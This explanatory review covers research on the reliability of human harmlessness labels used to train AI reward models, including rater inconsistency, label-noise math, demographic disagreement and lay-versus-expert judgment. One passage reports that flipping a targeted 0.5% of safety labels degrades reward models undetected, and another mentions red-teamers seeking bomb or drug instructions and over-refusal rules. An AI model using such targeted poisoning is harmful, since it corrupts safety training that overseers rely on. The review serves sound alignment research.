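Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether each person rated similar prompts consistently, which required no outside judge. They used two datasets scored on 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rate how much they like a chatbot's answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful a request is. They used software to measure the similarity of prompts that the same person had rated, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs above 0.9 in PRISM, but lowered the threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms because nobody there had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more.

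By this measure, 19.91% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.66% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Neither figure is very reliable. With the same similarity cut-off, 55% of the almost 44,000 PRISM pairs in the paper's appendix were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a consistent rater should give the two prompts different scores.

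The other three pairs are a fairer test, because the two prompts in each pair are the same request in different words. Of their paired ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of bank executives, but 22% for security research and 24% for tampering with a nuclear reactor. One person scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

Carelessness can't fully explain the reactor result. The average score was 15 points lower for the second wording, whereas random mistakes would have left the two averages about equal. Either the wording swayed many people in the same direction, or they saw a difference in risk missed by the one researcher who decided which prompts were equivalent.

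PRISM also contains exact repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, including the greeting that one person rated 10, 50 and 100. They concluded that the rater had no real opinion to report in 57% of the cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In 9% the rater had apparently misread the task, and in one case the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view. These percentages describe only people who contradicted themselves, and they are weak evidence about harm because 18 of the 44 exchanges were greetings, thanks and the like, and only four involved contested values.

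The most important finding for harmlessness labels is that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and reported that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The researchers measured consistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. By this measure, someone who scores every prompt about weapons high and every prompt about pranks low is consistent, but someone who scores a history question about weapons differently from a request for instructions may not be. Part of the 13-point gap could therefore reflect finer judgment by the more lenient raters. Dropping any half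 of the raters would also flip some verdicts. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does.

Screening out inconsistent people in advance looks difficult. Age, education, politics, religion and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the contradictions, so clearer tasks and better filters would not be enough to solve the problem. The contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks, and they depended on the wording and the subject. They accept that richer statistical models exist, with separate settings for each rater and item, but argue that absorbing the errors this way is not enough because the causes need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but an answer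 that changes with the wording calls for a better question. The researchers add that errors leaning one way do not average out over many labels.

The objection about cost is the easiest to answer, since they estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They concede that human preference labels may matter less as developers turn to synthetic feedback and automatic checks, although safety training still relies on human judgments about what is acceptable. They also accept that nobody knows how widespread these problems are in practice, or whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

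### How errors change the reward

Suppose that, without mistakes, raters would prefer response A to response B with probability $P$, and that accidents reverse a share ε of the labels regardless of which response they favour. A label then favours A either because the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or because the rater preferred B and slipped:

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

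If 95% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, 77% of the recorded labels favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.2. The ranking stays the same as long as the flip rate ε is below one half, because the response most raters prefer still gets most of the labels.

Label noise shrinks the reward gap most for pairs with the clearest preference. A close pair with $P = 0.6$ keeps about 60% of its gap, while the pair above keeps about 40%. With a flip rate of 20%, no pair can have a gap of more than 1.4 points, even if every rater would prefer the same response. This shrinkage matters when a developer adds the harmlessness reward to a helpfulness reward. A response that is 2.9 points more harmless would beat one that is two points more helpful, but it loses once noise cuts its harmlessness lead to 1.2 points.

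*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes one common adjustment, which is to assume a flip rate ε and train the model towards a preference of 1 − ε on each labelled pair instead of certainty. This limits how much the model can learn from any single wrong label, but it doesn't restore the lost gap.

Errors that lean one way can do worse damage. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use an equation with two error rates for labels on single responses, and the same form works for comparisons. If μ is the chance that a rater who would prefer A records B, and ν is the chance of the opposite mistake, then

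$$P_{\text{obs}} = \nu + (1-\mu-\nu)P$$

Setting both rates to ε gives the earlier equation. Suppose that response B contains impressive but broken web links, like those that Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred. On reflection, 70% of raters would choose A, but 40% of those raters pick B because of the links, and nobody errs in the other direction. Only 42% of the labels then favour A (0.6 × 0.7), so the reward model learns to score B higher. Overall, 28% of the labels are wrong. If that 28% error rate had applied equally to raters who would choose A and raters who would choose B, 59% of the labels would still have favoured A.

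Paying for more raters helps only with errors that they make independently. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are. For raters who are each right with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each rater is right 75.5% of the time and raters make errors independently, a majority of three is right on about 85% of pairs (0.43 for all three being right plus 0.42 for exactly two), and a majority of five is right on about 90%. If each rater has the same overall accuracy but all raters mislabel the same 20% of pairs, a majority of three is right on only 79%, and no panel of any size can exceed 80%.

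### Training on damaged and cleaned labels

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, tested how much it matters which comparisons contain errors. They trained two reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then altered some of the comparisons and retrained the models. They chose which ones to alter using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. With GPT-4o's help, they identified 32 features related to safety, then ranked the comparisons by how much more strongly the safe features appeared in the preferred response than in the rejected one. The table gives the models' scores on the safety part of RewardBench.

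| Change to the training data | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 5% of labels flipped at random | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| 0.5% flipped, most safety-relevant | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 5% flipped, most safety-relevant | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| 4% of comparisons removed at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% removed, lowest-ranked | 94.2 | 96.5 |

Flipping 5% of the labels at random made little difference, but the models lost eight or nine points when Shi and colleagues flipped 0.5% of the labels, about 500 comparisons, chosen to cause harm. The models' scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed, so a general quality check would have missed the damage. Human mistakes are unlikely to follow such a harmful pattern, but a bias that raters share could similarly concentrate errors on one kind of comparison.

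The gains from cleaning were smaller, at just under two points. Some of that may be chance, since randomly flipping 0.5% of the labels also raised the smaller model's score by almost a point. Removing more than 4% didn't improve results further, which Shi and colleagues attribute to losing rare borderline cases that the model needs.

Reward models can tolerate far more random error than this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained on a dataset of helpfulness ratings with half the labels replaced at random still scored 0.757 overall on RewardBench, where guessing gives about 0.5. Safety scores stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 under every kind of noise tested, except when all the labels were random. The paper suggests that safety preferences carry a clearer signal than others. Random noise also has a limited effect on RewardBench results because the benchmark checks only which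 response scores higher, and random errors shrink the gap between two scores long before they reverse the order.

Pan and colleagues studied how label errors affect the finished assistant. They treated the severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as correct, set 5% aside as a clean sample, and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied from item to item. Their method uses the clean sample to estimate how likely each remaining label is to be wrong, then adjusts the training loss so that the errors cancel on average. With a flip rate of 20% in both directions, for example, the adjusted loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label.

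An ordinary reward model trained on the damaged labels explained 65% of the variation in the correct ones, and the adjusted model explained 80%. When Pan and colleagues used one overall error rate for every label, the figure was only 69%, so most of the gain came from knowing where the errors were likely to be. They then used the reward models to train two small open models, which they tested on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Replacing the ordinary reward model with the adjusted one raised the safety score from 0.665 to 0.794 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.522 to 0.696 for Llama 3.1 8B.

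*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) proposes a related method that needs no clean sample. In Pan and colleagues' tests it brought Qwen3-8B to 0.727, about half of the improvement. The errors in all these tests were artificial, and any real mistakes in PKU-SafeRLHF remained in the labels the researchers treated as correct. To correct real labels with a method that needs a clean sample, a developer would first need a few per cent that are known to be right. Such a sample would be hard to get for harmlessness, since Chehbouni and colleagues' auditors disagreed on about three responses in ten.

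## When do raters disagree because their standards differ?

A clean sample of labels is hard to get partly because careful people hold different standards of harm. Researchers can recognise these differences because they recur among people of the same background, on the same kind of content, or across one person's answers. The pattern is visible in several research datasets because dozens of people rated each item.

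These datasets show that people disagree about what is harmful in fairly stable ways. A rater's race, gender or age usually explains little of the disagreement, though it explains more on certain subjects.

### A hundred raters on the same conversation

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. The larger set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. The smaller set contains 350 conversations and is better suited to comparing groups. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 Americans for it, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and race, and every rater judged every conversation. They dropped 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label,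 leaving 104 raters.

These raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, on subjects from dangerous advice to political endorsements. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall verdict was "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both sets in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of violence against Black Americans explain the gap.

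Race noticeably shifted judgments of whether the reply was unsafe, but two raters of the same race would still disagree nearly half the time. Two Black raters would give the same answer about 56% of the time and two White raters 52%, compared with 45% for a Black rater and a White rater.

Across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone once they allowed for combinations of the two. South Asian women called replies unsafe more often than White raters did, while East Asian women's odds of doing so were roughly half those of White men. Younger raters flagged replies as unsafe more often than older ones. Indigenous raters responded most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when experts considered it extreme, but these estimates are based on only ten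 people.

Individual differences were much larger. The statistical model gives each rater a personal tendency to call things unsafe. The spread in this tendency was 2.33 without demographic information and 2.25 with it, where 1 would mean that all raters had the same tendency. The paper also attributes about 30% of the variation in ratings to demographics and the round of data collection. That is hard to reconcile with the small change in spread, and with the fact that adding these factors raised the total share of variation the model explained only from 59% to 60%.

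In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used the 350 conversations to compare how much raters in each group agreed with each other and with everyone else. They measured agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with outsiders with a version of alpha for pairs of raters from different groups. The ratio of within-group agreement to agreement with outsiders is above 1 if members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders.

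| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| Multiracial | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.92 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |

Raters agreed with members of their own racial group about as much as with outsiders, and in three of the five groups they agreed slightly less with each other. If each group had its own standard, agreement within groups would be much higher. White men stood out because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. To test whether the results were due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters and recalculated the ratios of within-group agreement to agreement with outsiders. Only the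 ratio for White men remained significant after they corrected for the number of groups tested.

Geography may matter more. Prabhakaran and colleagues also examined social media posts that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. In six of eight world regions, raters agreed significantly more with people from their own region than with people from other regions, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.36. Agreement within each region was still low, with alpha below 0.15. The posts were not chatbot replies, but the result suggests that a study of only Americans misses some differences in standards.

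### Disputed images

In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues tested whether group differences can change the verdict on particular items. Their dataset, DIVE, consists of the 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images on which earlier raters had been most evenly split. The 637 new raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and each scored about 50 images on a scale from 1 to 5.

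The average differences were again small. When a Black rater and a White rater scored how harmful they personally found an image, the Black rater gave the higher score with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. When raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image, the probability for Black compared with White raters fell to 0.53. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what offends raters personally, more than what they think is harmful to others.

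Rastogi and colleagues then simulated the small panels that developers typically use. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether the first panel would flag the image and the second would pass it. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images where this happened in at least half the draws. In the "bias" category of 450 images, pools of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (about 6%) that the other pools passed. White raters instead passed 17 images that the other raters flagged.

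Random selection of panel members alone would rarely put an image on this list. If both panels came from the same population, the chance that the first flags an image and the second passes it would be at most 25%. But each image had only about 32 ratings, or roughly six from each ethnic group, and the simulation drew repeatedly from those same few people. Some images may therefore be on the list because of which six people happened to rate them. The images were also chosen because they were disputed, so the share among ordinary images would probably be lower than 6%.

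All this evidence comes from images, where a stereotype may depend on a visual detail that some viewers don't notice. It doesn't show that the same groups would flag a similar share of written responses.

### Predicting one person's ratings

Demographic groups are only a rough proxy for people's standards, so other studies looked at individuals. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The conversations focus on values and controversial subjects, where people are most likely to disagree. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good, so each applied a personal standard. This makes it difficult to tell whether people disagreed because their values differed or because they understood the task differently.

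In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans directly how harmful the same 150 requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The example of 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example of 100 was a question about trafficking children. A language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and Li and colleagues mostly selected versions from the middle of the range. Raters saw only the requests, so the results don't show how they would have judged the responses.

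The content of the request, including the kind of harm involved, explained the largest share of the variation in ratings (27%). Requests involving danger to children, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harms received lower ones. Raters disagreed most about requests of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

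Raters' traits, which included moral values and empathy as well as demographics, explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. People who used social media often or had encountered a lot of abuse online gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race did not predict scores by itself, though it slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation is between requests, which raters' traits cannot explain. The 2.3% therefore understates how much traits matter to disagreement about a single request.

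A person's own ratings predicted their other ratings better than the group's averages did. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the whole group's average ratings instead and 26 when it was given no examples. If people differed only through random mistakes, their own ratings would have helped no more than the group's averages.

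This is the best evidence that much of the disagreement about harm is stable, but it doesn't show that all of the stable disagreement reflects values. Some raters may use the top of the scale more often than others, and the model could learn that habit from 100 examples without learning anything about their views.

### How to refuse, more than whether to

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree, using two datasets of everyday requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair of responses for general quality. Leaving out ties and weak preferences, they found that raters favoured different responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded possible causes of the disagreement, often finding several for one pair.

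The most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Factual errors and broken output contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Two categories bear directly on harmlessness. In MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, 20% of disagreements involved two responses that both refused, but only 5% involved a choice between complying and refusing. One prompt asked why Latinos are "privileged". One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and rejected the premise. Other safety concerns contributed to 16% of the MultiPref disagreements. The HelpSteer2 sample had no cases where both responses refused.

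When both responses decline a request, raters are choosing between ways of declining, and preferring a brief apology to a correction isn't a mistake. This is consistent with the BeaverTails result that crowdworkers agreed much more often on whether an answer was safe than on which of two answers was safer.

Ordinary reward models, which give each response a single score, treat pairs that raters disagreed on much like pairs they agreed on. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models one pair of each kind at a time, the models identified the pair with disagreement 40% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

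Zhang and colleagues also built distributional reward models, which predict a range of rewards for each response. One design predicts the average and spread of each response's reward, which together give a range of possible gaps between two responses' rewards. It counts a gap of less than half a point as a tie, a gap of up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a strong preference. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted share of each verdict matches the raters' votes.

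Suppose the average gap is 0.5 in favour of response A, with a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of raters should then strongly prefer A, and 16% should strongly prefer B. If the average gap is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.5, about 67% of raters should see a tie, and almost nobody should have a strong preference. In both cases, 60% of the gaps favour A, so a Bradley–Terry model would represent both as a 60% preference for A, even though raters disagree strongly in the first case and are mostly indifferent in the second.

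Zhang and colleagues' distributional models picked out the contested pair 58% to 65% of the time. They predicted which response raters preferred about as well as ordinary models. A developer could use them to find pairs that need more raters, but the models would miss many.

### Sixty against forty

Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a response harmful and 40 do not. The way the developer records these votes affects what a reward model can learn from them.

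| Record | Value for this response | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmful | Which side is larger | The size of the minority |
| Average of yes-or-no votes | 0.6 | The size of each side | Who was on each side |
| Average of scores from 1 to 5 | 3.4, if the sides give 5 and 1 | The middle of the scores | Whether raters were divided |
| Predicted distribution | 60% give 5, 40% give 1 | The two sides and how far apart they are | Who was on each side |

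Majority vote gives this response the same label as one that 95 of 100 raters call harmful. With a smaller panel, the label could change depending on which raters are drawn. A majority of three raters drawn at random from this population would call the response harmful about 65% of the time, and a majority of five would do so about 68% of the time. The label also depends on the pool the raters come from. A majority of all 104 DICES raters called the lynching reply unsafe, but a majority of the White raters did not.

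Averaging yes-or-no votes preserves the exact split between raters, unless someone later rounds the average, for example from 0.6 to "harmful". Averaging scores on a scale can hide the split. If 60 raters give a 5 and 40 give a 1, the average is 3.4. It is also 3.4 if 60 give a 3 and 40 give a 4, although these raters nearly agree.

A model that predicts the whole distribution of scores can distinguish these two cases. One of the designs Zhang and colleagues tested predicts the share of raters who will give each score. They measured how divisive a response was by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. This gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the divided raters and zero for the others. The benefit depends on good predictions, which general-purpose chat models don't reliably make. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on predicting how groups of people answer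 questions. The best scored 40.8, where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed, but worsened them on questions that divided people.

None of these records shows whether the 60–40 split comes from two groups with firm, opposing views or from 100 undecided people who each have a 60% chance of answering "harmful". In a second vote, everyone in the two groups would repeat their answer, but only about 52% of the undecided people would.

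### Preserving disagreement or settling it

Many of the researchers who built these datasets argue that developers should preserve disagreement. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) argue that pushing raters towards consensus on a divisive subject doesn't make the label more correct. They add that a minority may know something the majority doesn't, citing a study of Twitter images in which community members recognised signs of gang activity that social work students had missed despite training on the subject. If a developer keeps only the majority label, nobody can later find out who objected or why.

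One argument for a single answer is that the assistant has to respond to a request somehow, and users need to be able to predict what it will do. A company may also have reasons for its policy that raters don't know. Safety experts who write rater guidelines also labelled the 350 DICES conversations. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, including 30% where the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". Wang and colleagues treat this as a difference in expertise, since the experts know the policy and the crowd knows how harm feels in daily life. A company that wants its policy applied could reasonably treat many of the crowd's differing labels as mistakes.

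Supporters of a single answer can also object that a group difference isn't necessarily a difference in values. Aroyo and colleagues and Prabhakaran and colleagues all acknowledge that they haven't fully separated sincere disagreement from error. Shuffling demographic details can show that a pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the members of a group may share a lack of training or a misunderstanding of the task. Screening out careless raters, in turn, risks removing sincere dissenters. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with others as one warning sign of unreliability, but sincere dissenters also disagree often. They inspected each person's answers before removing anyone, but they still had to judge which dissent to believe.

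The objection is stronger against giving each demographic group its own standard than against keeping individual votes. Group membership predicts a person's ratings poorly, so a model that assigned one view to all Black raters would misrepresent many of them. Keeping individual votes doesn't require assuming that a group shares one view, and the developer can still set a single policy. For example, the developer can see that raters split 60 to 40 on a response and still decide that the assistant should not give it.

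Zhang and colleagues mention a rule under which the assistant refuses if anyone considers compliance unsafe. This protects minorities but becomes very strict as the pool of raters grows. If each rater has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly objecting to a harmless response, at least one of five raters will object 23% of the time, and at least one of 100 will object more than 99% of the time. A developer using this rule would need to check objections or accept frequent over-refusal.

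Cost limits how much disagreement a dataset can record. Collecting 60 judgments on each of the 42,000 comparisons in Anthropic's base harmlessness data would take about 2.5 million judgments. Homan and colleagues recommend using more raters per item, even if each rater then labels fewer items. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest first having a very varied pool of raters label a small sample, to find out which differences between raters matter for that task, and then recruiting raters who differ in those ways.

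## Can non-specialists judge specialised hazards?

A more varied pool of raters doesn't help when a judgment depends on knowledge that few people have. Ganguli and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022, when some of their crowdworkers asked the model how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine and then had to pick the more harmful of two answers. The researchers admitted they did not know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the answers.

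Ganguli and colleagues suggested asking organisations that specialise in a field to attack the model, or letting crowdworkers flag attacks that need an expert to evaluate. The 2022 workers had no such flag, so the dataset does not distinguish a chemist's judgment from a guess. Ganguli and colleagues had also asked workers to rate how "actionable" the responses were, but they saw no clear signal in the ratings and did not report them.

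### Looking dangerous and being dangerous

A rater with no training in chemistry can see that a response has numbered steps and a confident tone, but can't tell whether the steps would work, and so may label fluent nonsense as harmful. In a cluster of 916 attacks in Anthropic's data, workers tried to get personal information out of the model. When Ganguli and colleagues reviewed the output, some of the addresses appeared to be made up. They found social security and driving licence numbers hard to verify, so they removed anything that might be real from the public dataset. A crowdworker in mid-conversation had even less chance of telling whether the information was real, and an invented recipe for a dangerous substance is harder to check than an address.

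A developer may want the assistant to refuse whether or not its answer would work, since a model that attempts an answer now may get it right after an upgrade. Mistaking a faulty answer for a dangerous one matters more when raters compare two responses. If one response gives a long procedure that would fail and the other gives a short hint that would help, a rater who goes by appearance marks the procedure as more harmful, and the reward model learns to favour the hint.

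Raters can also pass an answer that looks harmless but isn't, and suicide risk provides the clearest examples. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing a distressed user. Three clinicians rated each conversation, giving 270 ratings on each aspect of safety. Only four ratings faulted the chatbot for failing to flag signs of risk, but 144 found a high potential for harm because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

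The typical failure was therefore to recognise the distress without asking the necessary question, and a rater without clinical training could easily miss that omission. Lay raters can also misjudge what a reply does contain. For example, some of OpenAI's raters favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline, which is little use to people elsewhere.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) warn in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that each response can appear benign while the conversation as a whole puts the user at risk. OpenAI likewise describes signals of risk spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

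High agreement between lay raters would not rule out either mistake. Suppose the more dangerous-looking response is actually the more dangerous one in 70% of pairs, and each rater independently labels that response as more dangerous 90% of the time. Two raters then agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), but each is right on only 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1).

### Lay and expert judgments of the same answers

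Measuring how often this happens requires a study in which lay people and specialists label the same items for safety. Few such studies exist. The closest are on medicine, and there may be no public ones on biosecurity or cybersecurity.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, a model now long obsolete, answer 150 patients' questions from an online health service. Four physicians rated the answers for accuracy. The researchers then showed members of the public a selection of these answers mixed with doctors' own, without saying who had written which. Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors' advice.

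The physicians' labels are also imperfect. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the four physicians said "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than dangerous. In a follow-up, three of the physicians, who knew which answers came from AI, rated those answers significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. The original accuracy labels apparently came from physicians who knew the source, so some of the gap between the public and the experts may reflect the experts' distrust of AI.

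*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that used stronger models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered 30 medical questions from Reddit, and five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, including in potential harm, while the lay raters were about equally pleased with all three. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

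This fits the idea that lay raters respond to presentation but doesn't test it directly, because the lay raters weren't asked which answers were harmful. They scored trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice, while the physicians scored accuracy and harm.

Other work omits the comparison between lay and expert raters or makes it on different material. *MetaHarm* (2025) is a set of 19,422 YouTube videos that crowdworkers, GPT-4-Turbo and "domain experts" labelled for harm. The experts were ten students of communication and digital media who had trained on the project's categories, so their expertise was in applying the definitions. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) leaves out lay raters partly because they might not produce satisfactory labels in specialised fields, which is a reasonable assumption but needs to be tested.

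In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI wrote that most expert red-teamers lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to judge how harmful a model's output is. Anthropic had reported a similar limitation in crowdworkers three years earlier. Red-teamers break into AI systems professionally, so the limitation is not due to low pay or carelessness.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 responses

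Hiring specialists solves the problem only if they agree, or if one of them is demonstrably right. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested agreement among three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms of varying severity, some stated openly and some only hinted at, and collected 360 responses from four language models. After practising with the scales for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm, empathy, and "boundaries", which covers how clearly the response states an AI's limits.

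Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The ICC for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts and least about responses concerning ADHD, though the difference was only about a seventh of a point on the scale.

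One psychiatrist, Rater A, tended to score higher than Rater C, giving a higher score in 52% of cases and a lower one in only 15%. On boundaries, Rater C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In interviews afterwards, the three raters described different ideas of good care.

| Psychiatrist | Main concern | What counts as a serious failure | Average score |
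|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Could this response hurt someone? | Actively endangering the user | 4.19 |
| Rater B | Will this person go on to seek help? | A cold or generic reply that ends the conversation | 3.76 |
| Rater C | Does it suit the user's culture and circumstances? | Ignoring cultural assumptions or the limits of AI | 3.64 |

Rater C gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, and this is a clear case of genuine disagreement.

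The figures exaggerate how badly the three psychiatrists would do on harmlessness comparisons. The version of the ICC that Jafari and colleagues used counts raters as disagreeing even if one always scores exactly a point higher than another. If Rater A gives two responses a 4 and a 3, and Rater C gives them a 3 and a 2, none of the scores match but both raters prefer the first response. Krippendorff's alpha, which was −0.203 for boundaries, also counts such differences as disagreement. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither rater had ranked any response above another. The negative figure therefore doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked responses in opposite orders.

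Each psychiatrist in the study scored each response only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would have been. The paper describes 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so Rater C's very high harm scores could mean that the rater found the responses either very harmful or very good. If the raters were also unsure which way the scales ran, that confusion explains some of the low agreement on harm. The study had no lay group, so it can't show whether psychiatrists judge these responses better than crowdworkers.

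Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help. They argue that long discussion could lead raters to conform instead of judging independently, and that settling the dispute over boundaries would require a psychiatrist to give up a considered view. Rater B likewise said that there is no objective test for a good response.

### Narrower questions

Results from the suicide-risk project suggest that training and clearer questions reduce at least part of the disagreement. In an early round, Belli and colleagues gave 15 clinicians little training and a rubric whose options were hard to tell apart, then had them rate 75 simulated conversations. Two clinicians gave the same rating only 43% of the time, when chance alone would have produced a match about 40% of the time, judging from how often they used each rating.

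For the later study, Bentley and colleagues turned the rubric into a form with 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety. Six clinicians trained on it and received feedback between batches. Their alpha was 0.77, and pairs of them gave the same rating about 83% of the time. The rubric, the raters and the conversations had all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and may have shared its habits.

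The remaining disagreements were often extreme. The most common was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5% of mismatches, or nearly 5% of all pairs of ratings. This is partly because the worst item on the form determines the overall rating, so two clinicians who disagree about whether one sentence was an adequate referral can give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

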